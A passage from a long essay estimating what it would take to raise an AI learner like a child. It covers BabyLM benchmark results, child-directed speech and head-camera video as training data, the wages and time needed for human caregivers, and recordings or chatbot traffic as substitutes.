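This limitation matters a lot for an upbringing. A mother can tell her son once that the neighbour's dog bites, and he can act on it that afternoon. A language model does something similar through in-context learning, in which it uses information from the text it has just received without any change to its parameters. Charpentier and colleagues cite research that found the internal machinery for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. (Tokens are words or pieces of words, and English text has roughly four tokens for every three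 words.) On that evidence, a model would need some 20 to 40 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard before people could teach it much by telling it things.

A network that started with nothing and received one childhood of words would learn to produce fairly good sentences before it could communicate properly with its teacher through language, as Turing wanted. Until then, caregivers would have to rely on slow changes to its parameters.

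### Results from 2026

The organisers plan to hold the 2026 workshop in Budapest at the end of October. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), an entrant's paper, reports the highest EWoK score on the 100-million-word leaderboard at the time of writing, 59.54%. That is only about one point above GPT-BERT's score from two years earlier.

The same model beat a GPT-2 baseline on eight of nine tests. The exception was Global PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense that the organisers had kept hidden until shortly before the deadline (*Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, 2026). One hidden test is weak evidence, but the result fits the pattern of models improving more on language than on knowledge of the world.

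The leaderboard also suggests that these models learn words in a different order from children. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* gives the GPT-2 baseline a score of −11.58 for age of acquisition, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.12 with the ages at which children learn words. The baseline therefore had a slight tendency to learn words earlier if children learn them later. One of the new models showed no reliable relationship.

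Grammar scores vary with the language and the test. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) trained a model on 100 million words for use with Quebec French, and the model scored 85.97% on a French counterpart of BLiMP. On 6 May, the best English score on the challenge's 100-million-word track was 80.75%. The two tests contain different sentences, so these scores don't show that French is easier to learn.

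China held its own version of the competition this year, with a limit of 102 million words and no cap on how many times a model could be trained on them. Song, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge*, report results from 18 teams. The best score for language understanding was 60.99, from a model with only 14 million parameters. BERT-base-Chinese, which was trained on more text than the rules allowed, scored 66.00, but the newer Qwen3-0.6B, also trained on a large corpus, scored 57.82. The tests suited networks that process a sentence in both directions, which Qwen3 doesn't do, so the type of network can matter as much as the amount of text.

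The Chinese challenge also tested knowledge of written characters, where explicit teaching made a big difference. The overall winner's training data included 6.8 million words of statements about how characters sound and which parts they contain. It scored 91.56 on these tasks, compared with 61.24 for Qwen3-0.6B. The model could apply what it had learned about sounds to new pairs of characters, but its knowledge of a character's structure depended much more on having seen that particular fact. Chinese children also learn characters largely from lessons. Direct instruction can therefore make up for some of the missing text, provided someone knows in advance which facts the learner will need.

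Arranging the text from easy to hard has been less successful. Many BabyLM entrants have tried this because children hear simpler sentences first, but Bazin and colleagues find no consistent benefit from orders chosen by hand. Orders that adapt to what is currently difficult for the model seem to work better. In the Chinese challenge, a team that trained on short sequences before longer ones raised its average score slightly, from 59.70 to 60.99.

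### Child-directed speech as training text

If parents' speech were especially good training text, a developer who used more of it might need fewer words in total. Some of its features could help a beginner. Jumelet and colleagues describe it as short, simple and repetitive, with a vocabulary mostly limited to everyday things. Parents also often say the same thing several ways in a row, as in "Where's the ball? Can you see the ball? The ball's under there." Akari Haga and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write more of these rephrasings and found that adding them could improve small models, although the best proportion wasn't clear.

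Comparisons of child-directed speech with other text give mixed results. In *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*, Binyamin and Sulem (2026) trained small models on English, French or both, keeping the amounts of text equal. Child-directed speech led to better grammar judgements when a model learned only one language. Wikipedia led to better results on tasks about meaning with all three network designs they used. This is roughly what one would expect, because an encyclopedia covers many more subjects than family conversation does.

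Other experiments had conflicting results on grammar. Francesca Padovani and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on 4.3 million words of either CHILDES or Wikipedia, and both scored 61% on BLiMP. They also tied on Zorro, a similar test that uses only words common in speech to children, so unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't explain the result. But in Yang and colleagues' experiment, models trained on a corpus with a large share of transcribed speech beat those trained on Wikipedia at constructions that children learn early, by 65% to 49% at 10 million words and 69% to 57% at 50 million.

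Bazin and colleagues conclude from such results that language models and infants learn in different ways. They argue that if a model learned like an infant, training it on more realistic language should help consistently. The conclusion may well be right, but this argument for it is fairly weak, because a transcript leaves out much of what makes speech to a child useful. When the father in the kitchen says "Kettle. It's hot", his daughter has just pointed at the kettle and can see it and feel the steam. A model trained on the transcript gets only the three words, without the object, the voice or the timing, which mattered so much in the experiments with live and recorded speakers. A model's small gains from transcripts are therefore weak evidence about the value of parents' speech.

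### Photographs and head cameras

Adding pictures hasn't helped models in BabyLM so far, though it should bring them closer to a child's experience. The organisers offered a corpus in which half of the 100 million words came with a total of 2.9 million images. In 2024, three teams entered eight models, and none beat the organisers' reference models. The only entry in 2025 scored 26.7 on the visual tests, compared with 49.7 for the best reference model. Pictures didn't improve language either. The best reference model with images averaged 55.8 on the language tasks, below the 63.0 that GPT-BERT achieved from text alone. In one entry described in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop*, models with images also did worse on purely linguistic tests.

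These results are poor evidence that sight is unimportant. Few teams took part, and those that used the organisers' corpus got half of their words from captions. The organisers also supplied images already processed by another network, which Charpentier and colleagues say may have held entrants back. And a captioned photograph is unlike most of what a child sees, since nobody moves, nothing happens next, and the child can't pick anything up.

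Video from cameras worn on children's heads is closer to what a child sees and hears. The SAYCam collection, which Jessica Sullivan and colleagues published in 2021, contains about 415 hours from three children aged between 6 and 32 months, who wore a camera for roughly two hours a week. *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child* (Wai Keen Vong, Wentao Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours from one of these children. Those hours cover about 1% of the child's waking time between 6 and 25 months and contain roughly a quarter of a million spoken words.

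Their network learned to match each transcribed utterance with its video frames and to tell these apart from frames from other utterances. The researchers then gave it a word such as "ball" or "crib" and four images from the child's surroundings. It chose the right image about 62% of the time, where guessing would get 25%. With pictures of objects on a plain background, which looked quite different from those in the child's home, it was right only about 35% of the time.

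This is a good result for so little data, and it suggests that a learner can pick up some word meanings just by noticing what tends to be in view when people say a word. But the main test covered only 22 categories, nearly all of them visible things or places, and no verbs, sentences or what people wanted. The network also received typed transcripts, so it never had to pick out words from speech, as an infant must.

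Training on vision alone gives similar results. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake (2024) trained networks on about 200 hours of video from one SAYCam child, with no words or labels. The best networks averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by category. They learned to recognise broad categories and locate objects. Related models that filled in missing parts of an image got colours and rough outlines right but did poorly on finer detail.

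Bria Long and colleagues (2024) then released BabyView, a larger collection with 493 hours of sharper video from children aged six months to five years. Models improved when trained on more of it, but they still did worse than models trained on curated collections, especially on visual tasks. Blurry video from older cameras therefore doesn't seem to be the only problem. Even this collection amounts to only about 41 days of one child's waking life, at 12 hours a day, so no one has yet tested what a model would learn from a full childhood of video.

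### Why children learn more from each word

The learning method explains at least part of the gap. In 2025, the organisers trained GPT-2 and GPT-BERT, with about the same number of parameters, on ten passes through the same 100 million words. GPT-2 averaged 55.4 on the language tasks, while versions of GPT-BERT scored between 57.8 and 63.0. Better methods can therefore produce better models from the same words, and future methods may produce much better ones. But the world-knowledge score has barely changed in two years of competition since GPT-BERT, so the rest of the gap seems unlikely to close soon.

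Innate structure could explain some of what remains. Many linguists have argued that children must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider, because what they hear is compatible with many grammars besides the correct one. The failures on question formation fit this idea. Some researchers have claimed that language models refute it, but Bazin and colleagues reply that the models that do well were trained on far more text than any child receives, and that models trained on a child's quantity still make the mistakes the argument predicts. They add that these failures don't prove the linguists right, because a different network without built-in grammar might succeed. Whatever is innate must also fit in the human genome, which contains less than a gigabyte of information. That is too little to hold trillions of words' worth of experience, but easily enough for some useful biases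 about how to learn.

Children also have much more data than a word count suggests. A toddler spends thousands of hours looking at, touching and dropping things, and most of what EWoK tests is obvious to someone who has done that. Mueller and colleagues point out that blind children learn to talk largely without difficulty, so sight can't be essential for language. But blind children still move about, handle objects and feel what happens. A network trained on BabyLM's photographs or the head-camera videos can't do this. The videos only show the results of a child's choices about where to look and what to reach for.

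Of the possible explanations for the gap, interaction would matter most to someone who wanted to raise an AI. Children learn better when people reply to them promptly, and training on a fixed corpus includes no replies. BabyLM researchers have tried adding replies from a teacher model, but this has not yet beaten ordinary training on text. The best evidence that interaction matters still comes from the short experiments with children. A gap of five orders of magnitude probably has several causes, and no experiment has yet varied them separately in the same learner.

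Some of these causes would be much cheaper for a developer to address than others. A better learning method costs nothing extra per childhood, and a robot or a simulated world could provide objects to drop without taking up a caregiver's time. If neither closes the gap, hired people certainly can't close it by talking more, because 10 trillion words would take over 1.1 billion hours to say. It would be more practical to pretrain the learner on ordinary text until it understands what people say to it, and to use the caregivers' hours to teach it how to behave.

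However, that learner would already have picked up habits from the text it was trained on. About 70% of the words in BabyLM's corpus came from child-oriented sources, but Gul and colleagues report that models trained on it could produce hate speech. A later analysis found racist and sexualised sentences in the corpus, and the organisers released a cleaned version for 2026. A developer who pretrains on 10 trillion words would have 100,000 times as much text to check before caregivers started interacting with the model.

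## Hiring people to raise one artificial learner

A large AI developer could easily afford the labour for one upbringing. Having an adult with the learner for every waking hour up to age 18 would cost about $2.3 million at a childcare worker's wage, or about $15 million at the rates professionals get for training AI, including overheads. Time is a tighter limit, because hiring more people doesn't make a conversation faster.

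### From hours to wages

The developer first has to decide how much of a childhood to supply. The cheapest option is to pay only for talk, and a child's first three years contain 790 to 2,400 hours of it. A full-time job in the United States comes to 2,080 paid hours a year, of which perhaps 1,800 remain after holidays, illness and training. One full-time worker would therefore need five to sixteen months to supply the talk, and five months is the better guess for an average child.

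Developers would have to pay caregivers for more than the time they spend speaking, though. The father in the kitchen needed two seconds to say "Kettle. It's hot", but he had to be there when his daughter pointed. A paid caregiver also has to listen, so if the learner talks as much as the caregiver, 800 hours of caregiver speech would take 1,600 hours of work, plus any time spent waiting for the learner to do something worth answering.

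A developer who wanted to match everything parents actively do would need about 16,000 hours, or nine worker-years. The upper extreme is to have one adult present for all 92,000 waking hours, which would take 51 worker-years, or nearly three full-time staff for 18 years (14 × 365 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 2.8). That is more than most children get, since the middle estimate for having a caregiver present was 59,000 hours.

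The median American childcare worker earned $16.82 an hour in 2025, and only a tenth earned more than $22.12, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 39-9011.00*. People paid to train AI systems tend to earn more. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article from Dagens PS, gives an average of $31 an hour, with $12 to $25 for simple tasks. It lists an average of $111 at Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade training material for AI developers. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

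Advertised rates can be misleading. Dagens PS also describes a company that promised at least €26 an hour for labelling data in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn were complaining of pay as low as €3. The $31 and $111 averages both come from Mercor, which has an interest in making the work look well paid.

It is unclear which of these wages applies. Childcare is the most similar job, but a developer might want teachers or psychologists and have to outbid other employers for them. Mercor's listing for an *Expert Model Trainer*, open to any academic or working professional with good research skills, offers $50 to $140 an hour. Neither market selects for patience and honesty over many years, which a developer who wants to pass on good values would presumably care about most.

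Wages are only part of the bill. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, so its clients spend about $1.50 for every dollar a contractor receives. A developer who employed caregivers directly could easily end up with a similar ratio:

- paid hours that nobody works add 16% (2,080 ÷ 1,800);
- one supervisor for every ten caregivers, on double pay, adds 20%;
- employer taxes and insurance add perhaps 10%.

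Together these multiply the wage by about 1.5 (1.16 × 1.2 × 1.1). Generous health insurance or an expensive building would push this up.

Developers would probably have to supervise the caregivers they hire. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly because it has caught some of them using AI to critique the AI. A bored caregiver might likewise let a chatbot talk to the learner, and the developer would then be paying a person for conversation the chatbot produced.

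Turnover, on the other hand, would add little to the budget, though it could affect the learner much more seriously. MyFuture's *Childcare Workers* projects about 160,200 openings a year, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Childcare Workers* counts 991,600 jobs, which suggests that around 16% of workers need replacing each year. The rate at any one workplace is probably higher, because people also move between childcare jobs. At 16%, 2.8 posts would need about eight replacements over 18 years (2.8 × 0.16 × 18). If each newcomer spent 150 hours alongside the person leaving, the handovers would add 1,200 hours, or a little over 1% of the total.

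The table multiplies each wage by 1.5.

| What the developer pays for | Hours | Worker-years | At $16.82 an hour | At $31 an hour | At $111 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk, first three years | 800 | 0.4 | $20,000 | $37,000 | $133,000 |
| Talk, birth to 18 | 4,800 | 2.7 | $121,000 | $223,000 | $799,000 |
| Active care, birth to 18 | 16,000 | 8.9 | $404,000 | $744,000 | $2.7 million |
| Caregiver present, birth to 18 | 59,000 | 33 | $1.5 million | $2.7 million | $9.8 million |
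| Every waking hour, birth to 18 | 92,000 | 51 | $2.3 million | $4.3 million | $15.3 million |

With civil rights attorneys at $400 an hour, the last row would come to $55 million.

### What developers already pay people to do

These sums are small by the industry's standards. In *How Meta's Scale Deal Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025), Garrett Lord put spending on human data at around $1 billion a year for each of the leading AI companies. Lord runs Handshake, which sells such data, so he has some reason to describe the market as large. But *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, gives a higher estimate from investors and people in the industry: over $10 billion that year, mostly from about five companies, or roughly $2 billion each. There are no good statistics, according to the article.

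By Lord's figure, the $4.3 million upbringing would be 0.4% of what a leading developer spends on human data in a year. Twenty full upbringings, to allow for the failed pupils Turing expected, would cost $86 million.

The revenues of the companies that supply the workers support the same conclusion. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of general-purpose AI models. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained, and 茄子 (2026) relays them in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Handshake's revenue from AI training had reached nearly $1 billion a year by the time of publication, up from $550 million that January.

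Mercor claims on its website to pay its experts $4 million a day. This is plausible, since its revenue in June was running at $2 billion a year, and two thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day. At $111 an hour, $4 million pays for 36,000 hours of work. At that rate, Mercor's experts work as many hours every two and a half days as a child is awake in 18 years.

Developers spend far more on computing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. The $15.3 million cost of the upbringing is about 0.3% of that.

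The existing workforce, however, does a very different job from a caregiver's. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a former content marketer who goes by Katya. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for a good answer. On her second, she graded conversations that chatbots had already had with other people. Developers pay for judgements like these, which they can store and reuse. Katya had no chance to reply to the model while it was trying something, as a person raising it would need to do.

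### A week of experience and seven months of conversation

Byrnes objects to the loving family because of the difference in speed between chips and brains. A chip might switch about every half a nanosecond, while most operations in a neuron seem to be accurate to about five milliseconds, which would make chips about ten million times faster. Even if engineers turn out to be 10,000 times worse than the brain at making many parts work at once, a brain-like learner would still run 1,000 times faster than a brain, and 20 years of experience would take about a week (20 × 365 ÷ 1,000 = 7.3 days). Byrnes presents this as a rough illustration. He has little confidence in the figure for neurons and thinks the real speedup could be much lower or even higher.

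If the upbringing included 5,000 hours of live contact, slightly more than the 4,800 hours a child is spoken to before age 18, the contact would take 208 days running around the clock, with about five full-time workers taking turns. Nearly all of the training time would be spent waiting for people to speak. At the same pace, the 16,000 hours of active care would take 22 months, and the 92,000 waking hours would take ten and a half years.

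The problem arises at speedups well below 1,000. At 35 times the speed of a brain, 20 years of experience take 208 days, and at any higher speed live contact is the slower part. At ten times, the experience takes two years, which is long enough for the conversations. So a developer whose learner was only a little faster than a person could supply the contact without much delay.

A fast learner would also have trouble getting a prompt reply. At 1,000 times human speed, a caregiver's one-second pause lasts the learner about 17 minutes. In the experiments with babbling, infants learned nothing measurable from mistimed replies. Nobody knows whether a machine would be equally sensitive to timing. The developer could slow the learner down during conversations or let it work on something else in the gaps. Slowing it down would give up its speed advantage for those hours, but speed is of no use while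 a person is talking.

Byrnes infers that developers who insisted on live contact would be at a competitive disadvantage. A team probably wouldn't get its design right the first time. Ten consecutive attempts would take ten weeks without caregivers, but nearly six years if each included 5,000 hours of conversation. Teams that believed, rightly or wrongly, that the conversation was unnecessary would finish long before the careful ones. He therefore wants researchers to look for ways to keep the prosocial result with as little live interaction as possible. He still thinks a loving family would probably provide the right life experience for a learner with the right innate drives.

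The most worrying possibility is that teams will convince themselves their system doesn't need an upbringing. A team with good evidence for this loses nothing by skipping the upbringing, but competition rewards teams for deciding quickly whether or not their evidence is good.

Byrnes suggests a partial solution. Ten copies of the learner could each talk to a different person for an hour, and the developer could then merge what they had learned. He expects this to teach the learner almost as much as ten conversations in a row, especially if the conversations covered different topics. With a hundred copies, 5,000 hours of contact would fit into 50 hours, for the same wages. Developers already do something similar when they train neural networks on many examples at once and combine the resulting changes.

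Merging copies is less convincing for the learning that matters most here. If a child breaks a promise on Monday, her mother can bring it up on Tuesday, see whether she is sorry, and trust her with something small on Wednesday. Each step depends on the last, so a hundred copies couldn't do them at the same time. A developer might teach manners and facts about people in parallel but still have to build a relationship at human speed.

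The developer could also test many designs at full speed without caregivers, then bring them in only for the most promising one, as suggested earlier for a learner already pretrained on text. This would help a lot if most failures showed up before the upbringing began, but much less if designs most often failed in how they responded to being cared for.

Finally, seven months may be an acceptable delay. A developer could spend 208 days on an upbringing and still finish first if it were a year ahead of its rivals, but not if it were only a month ahead. A law or agreement binding every developer would remove this disadvantage. Governments and companies would be unlikely to accept such a rule without good evidence that an upbringing makes AI safer, and collecting that evidence would require several slow upbringings.

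### Strangers in a virtual playroom

Developers have already collected human interaction on the scale of a childhood to train a learner, but most of it was between people, without the learner present. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group built a simulated room with toys and furniture, where pairs of people controlled virtual robots. One person got a prompt, such as to ask the other player to bring an object, and typed an instruction based on it. The other tried to carry out the instruction.

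The group recorded 610,608 of these episodes, which lasted 55 seconds on average. That is about 9,300 hours, or 18,700 if each player's time counts separately. Counting separately would explain why the researchers describe the total as about two years. They compare this with the time a child takes to become fluent in speech.

The number of words is also fairly close to what a child receives. With about one instruction per episode and 7.5 words per instruction, the instructions contain around 4.6 million words, slightly below the 5 to 7 million that people direct at a typical child in three years. But the players used only about 550 different words, and the researchers included just two kinds of interaction, questions and instructions, leaving play and dialogue for later.

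The group wanted to train the learner while it interacted with people, but considered this impractical. Its explanation makes Turing's worry about reward and punishment more precise. A teacher's yes or no provides a full bit of information only if the learner succeeds about half the time. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, almost every answer is "no", and each provides about 0.011 bits on average. At 55 seconds an attempt, the teacher would watch for about 15 hours to see one success.

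An untrained learner rarely reaches the situations that a competent person would, so nobody can correct how it behaves in them. The researchers therefore first trained the learner to imitate the recorded players, then had it practise with another artificial agent in the human's role.

A year later, for *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), DeepMind recorded five-minute sessions in a larger simulated house. The 310,075 sessions add up to 2.94 years, or about 25,800 hours, well above the 16,000 hours of active care in a childhood. Each session needed two players, so the recordings took over 51,000 hours of people's time. At $31 an hour with the same overheads, they would have cost about $2.4 million. Players were idle for 69% of an average session.

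The resulting agent did what people asked 75% of the time when they weren't trying to trip it up. It sometimes asked for clarification, and it could learn new objects and the words for them within hours of experience. This is encouraging for someone who hopes to spend little live time on each lesson. But the agent could learn this quickly only because it had first been trained on years of recorded behaviour, much as a language model has to be trained on a great deal of text before anyone can instruct it.

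In 2022 Josh Abramson and colleagues at DeepMind came closer to live teaching in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People marked when an agent seemed to be getting nearer to its goal or further from it. A model trained on these marks, rather than the people themselves, then rewarded the agent, and the agent improved.

People have taught robots in person, usually for short periods. Caroline Lyon, Chrystopher Nehaniv and Joe Saunders (2012), in *Interactive Language Learning by Robots*, had 34 people talk for about eight minutes each to DeeChee, a child-sized humanoid robot. DeeChee began by babbling random syllables and became more likely to produce those it heard often. When it said something like a word, the person could praise it, which made the robot more likely to repeat the word. After a few minutes it was usually producing some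 simple words, though it did not understand them. The conversations totaled about four and a half hours (34 × 8 ÷ 60), roughly what a toddler gets in a week.

More recent robots can take spoken advice in the middle of a task. In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), by Lucy Xiaoyang Shi and colleagues, people watched a robot do tasks such as packing a bag and told it things like "move a bit to the left". The robot adjusted at once, and the researchers later trained it on these corrections so that it needed fewer of them. This resembles a parent correcting a child much more than grading stored answers does. But the robot had already learned the movements from human demonstrations, and the corrections were about where to put things, not how to treat people.

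Some developers have described their work as raising a child. Around 2000, an Israeli company called Artificial Intelligence had the language specialist Anat Treister-Goren raise a text program named HAL through typed conversation. The company claimed that experts took HAL's transcripts for those of a toddler. In New Zealand, Mark Sagar and his colleagues built BabyX, an animated infant that watches its user through a camera and can learn to name what it sees. In 2024, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence presented a virtual girl called Tong Tong and said she had the abilities of a three- or four-year-old.

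Claims that a system has reached the equivalent of a certain human age are hard to use in estimating how much caregiver interaction a learner needs, because they describe abilities that may have been programmed rather than taught. To learn anything about the effect of upbringing, one would need to know how many hours of interaction the system had and with how many caregivers, and to compare it with a system of the same design that had no caregivers.

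### What a wage doesn't secure

The contractors who now train AI would make unreliable parents, because their projects are short and can end abruptly. One contractor, Katya, had her first project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor announced a few days later that it was over. Mercor then offered her another job, with an introductory meeting on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed. According to Mint, contractors may stay on one project for weeks or even months, which is long for this kind of work but much shorter than a childhood.

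About 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week, according to beSpacific. If together they work 36,000 hours a day, each works about eight hours a week. At that rate, a learner awake for 98 hours a week would need about twelve caregivers. If each stayed for three months, the learner would meet more than 800 over 18 years. BaYaka children also have many caregivers, but their main caregivers don't leave when a project ends.

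A developer could come much closer to the stability of a family by paying caregivers to stay. With three full-time posts and 16% turnover, the learner would have about eleven main caregivers over 18 years. Higher pay for those who stayed would reduce that number, and even a 50% bonus would only raise the cost of covering every waking hour at childcare wages from $2.3 million to $3.5 million. If the upbringing took 208 days, most of the staff would probably stay until the end. But employees could still resign at any time, or the company could cancel the project.

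It is unclear how much continuity an artificial learner needs. The Romanian orphanage trial doesn't establish this even for children, because moving to a family changed so much else. A developer could give all its caregivers detailed notes on earlier interactions, as nurseries do on a small scale, but the notes wouldn't make a new caregiver love the learner as an earlier one did.

Affection is harder to require by contract. Nannies are paid and still often become very fond of the children they look after, but that is partly because they are caring for a child. Byrnes expects people to care more about AI systems that have charisma and cute animated faces, and a developer could design for that. It could also ask its staff to act warmly whatever they felt. That might be enough for a learner that only receives typed words, but staff would find it difficult to keep up the act for thousands of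 hours, and a learner that noticed would be learning from an example of pretence.

A program also has no body to look after. Holding, feeding and washing take up a good part of a young child's care, and a developer could save money by leaving out those hours. But when a baby cries from hunger and someone comes, the baby also learns something about people. If Byrnes is right that experience works only through innate drives, a learner can learn from being comforted only if it has a need that a person can meet. Designers could create such a need, for example by building a robot whose battery only its caregivers can charge, but they would then have to hire caregivers for nights as well.

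## Replacing hired caregivers with recordings, users or other AI systems

The main problem with hired caregivers is that they are slow. Five thousand hours of live contact would take 208 days around the clock at each attempt, even if the system could learn faster. Recordings of family life, users of an existing chatbot and other AI systems could each supply some of the interaction faster and more cheaply. For each source, a developer would want to know how many hours exist, whether the source responds to what the learner does, whether it lasts long enough for a relationship to form, and whose values the learner would pick up.

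Recordings can't respond to a learner. Users can, but they are strangers who mostly want something done. A teacher model looks the most promising because it can respond at any speed for as long as the developer likes. However, teacher models have so far taught small learners very little about conversation, and the teacher would also need a source for its own values.

### The stock of recorded childhoods

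The recordings closest to a child's own view come from head cameras, and there are few of them. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) reports about 500 hours in the SAYCam collection, with 221, 141 and 137 hours from its three children, though other counts are nearer 400. BabyView started with 493 hours. Its *Dataset* page lists 894 hours in the first release of 2025 and 1,428 in the second, with a goal of 4,000 hours, or about one year of a child's life. If the second release includes the first, SAYCam and BabyView together hold about 1,900 hours, or 160 days at 12 hours a day.

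*EgoBabyVLM* (2026) calls BabyView the largest collection of its kind. BabyView's transcripts are rough because software produced them. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) uses 325 hours of speech from 19 of the families and reports a word error rate of 0.35, or about one mistake for every three words.

Cameras fixed to walls and ceilings collect far more. In the Human Speechome Project, Deb Roy of MIT recorded his own son at home from birth, collecting about 90,000 hours of video and 140,000 hours of audio. These totals count every device separately. Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* mentions 11 cameras, so the video covers roughly 8,200 hours of the boy's life (90,000 ÷ 11). That fits Roy's estimate, made before he had finished, that he would capture about 70% of his son's waking hours in the first two years, and part of the third.

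*The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest collection, recordings of 17 infants in 15 American homes made between 2022 and 2025. A typical home had 11.9 recorded hours a day over 944 days, so the project covers something like 168,500 hours of family life (11.9 × 944 × 15), or less than two childhoods of 92,000 waking hours each. The paper's headline figure is 1.18 million hours, equal to almost 13 childhoods, but it counts many moments more than once because the homes had 132 devices between them, many of which recorded at the same time.

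| Collection | What it contains | Hours of childhood | Share of 92,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAYCam | Head-camera video, 3 children | 500 | 0.5% |
| BabyView, second 2025 release | Head-camera video | 1,428 | 1.6% |
| Speechome | Home video and audio, 1 child | 8,200 | 9% |
| Study of 1,001 children | Daylong audio | 41,000 | 45% |
| First 1,000 Days | Home video and audio, 17 children | 168,500 | 183% |

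The hours in the table add up to about 220,000, or 2.4 childhoods. Nearly all of them come from before the age of four, so a developer would have enough to cover the first years several times but almost nothing on how parents deal with a nine-year-old who steals or a teenager who lies. There seems to be no comparable collection for older children.

A developer couldn't use all of these hours either. Raviv and colleagues describe the Speechome recordings as inaccessible for further research. Researchers can apply for SAYCam and BabyView, but BabyView's access agreement bars them from redistributing the data or identifying the families. Families also have six months to withdraw any part of a recording. In the First 1,000 Days project, families made 101 deletion requests covering 297 hours, and at 18 each child will be able to have the whole record deleted. If a company had already trained an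 AI on that record, deleting the files would not remove what the AI had learned from them.

Combining short recordings from many families would also lose the speech patterns particular to each household. Raviv and colleagues transcribed between 2,000 and 6,000 hours of speech for each infant and found that every household had its own stable pattern of vocabulary, which occasional sampling failed to capture. A learner trained on an hour from each of ten thousand homes would therefore get a blend of many families instead of the consistent speech of one. The 944-day recordings avoid this problem because they would let a learner watch the same few people for two and a half years, although those people could not respond to it.

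### Video at a thousand times normal speed

Because video can play faster than real time, a learner that ran 1,000 times faster than a brain could watch 92,000 hours of it, the waking time in a childhood, in under four days. It would also have plenty of material if the videos didn't need to show children. YouTube has said that people upload more than 500 hours of video a minute, which is 720,000 hours a day, or the waking time of nearly eight childhoods.

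Byrnes suggests that a brain-like learner might do much of its social learning this way. In his account of human social drives, people tend to copy someone they admire and adopt that person's values. They are less inclined to copy someone they look down on, and may deliberately do the opposite. A father has little say in whether his son admires him more than the classmate who gets into fights. A developer, however, could have people label which characters in the videos deserve admiration, then adjust how positively the learner's model of the world rates each of them. Byrnes offers this as speculation and says he doesn't know whether it would work.

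It would work only if the learner had the innate drive that makes admiration matter, and if someone could find the learner's internal representation of a particular person and change its rating. Real people are also hard to label. A mother may be patient at breakfast and scream at her children at bedtime. If she is labeled as deserving admiration, the learner might copy the screaming too.

Labelling each scene would be safer but more expensive. If someone watched all 92,000 hours at normal speed for $31 an hour, with the same overheads as before, the labels would cost $4.3 million, the same as having a caregiver present for every waking hour. The developer would have to pay this only once, because it could reuse the labels in every later attempt. Many people could also label scenes at the same time before training began, which would remove the delay.

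Even labeled video wouldn't respond to the learner. If the learner told a lie, nobody on the screen would trust it less the next day, and the experiments on babies' babbling suggest that responses matter for at least some kinds of learning. The people on video are also an odd choice of role models. The families in the First 1,000 Days project were willing to live with cameras for years, and many people on YouTube behave as they do to attract viewers.

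### A day of chatbot traffic

Chatbot users respond to what a system has just said, and there are many of them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, reported that in July 2025 about 700 million people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or 2.6 billion a day. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so the number of messages is probably higher now.

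A message and its reply are roughly one conversational turn. Users sent 2.57 billion messages a day in July 2025, which is about as many turns as 1,700 childhoods contain at the middle estimate of 1.5 million each. Counting words gives a similar answer. If an average message has 30 words, which is a guess, users wrote 77 billion words a day. A child spoken to for 4,800 hours hears between 29 and 43 million words, so each day's messages contained as many words as 1,800 to 2,700 childhoods. If each message took half a minute to write, users spent 21 million hours a day writing, as much time as the active care in 1,300 childhoods.

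The supply of hired caregivers is tiny compared with this traffic. But an average user sent only about 26 messages a week, and at that rate would need about 1,100 years to supply as many turns as one childhood contains. A learner raised on this traffic would therefore interact with an enormous number of people, each only briefly.

A chatbot also wouldn't remember its users the way a child remembers her family. Commercial chatbots can keep notes about a user for later conversations, but the notes belong to that user's account. The model's parameters, which all its users share, don't usually change while people are talking to it. Developers who train on the conversations generally do so later, when they update the model or build the next one. If a user tells the chatbot that its joke was cruel, it may apologise at once, but any lasting change to the model comes weeks or months later, possibly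 in its successor.

The content of the conversations is also unlike parenting. Chatterji and colleagues found that nearly 80% of conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. About 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. That is around 49 million messages a day, or more than 30 childhoods of turns, but they are mostly about the user's own relationships. Someone who asks for help with a difficult sister isn't trying to teach the chatbot how to treat a sibling, and may close the window rather than correct poor advice.

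Consent is another difficulty. Companies commonly let users choose whether their conversations are used for training, and many people accept the default without much thought. Users who agree to help a company improve its product haven't necessarily agreed to help raise a new kind of mind. They also tell chatbots about other people, who haven't consented to either use.

### Users who reward flattery

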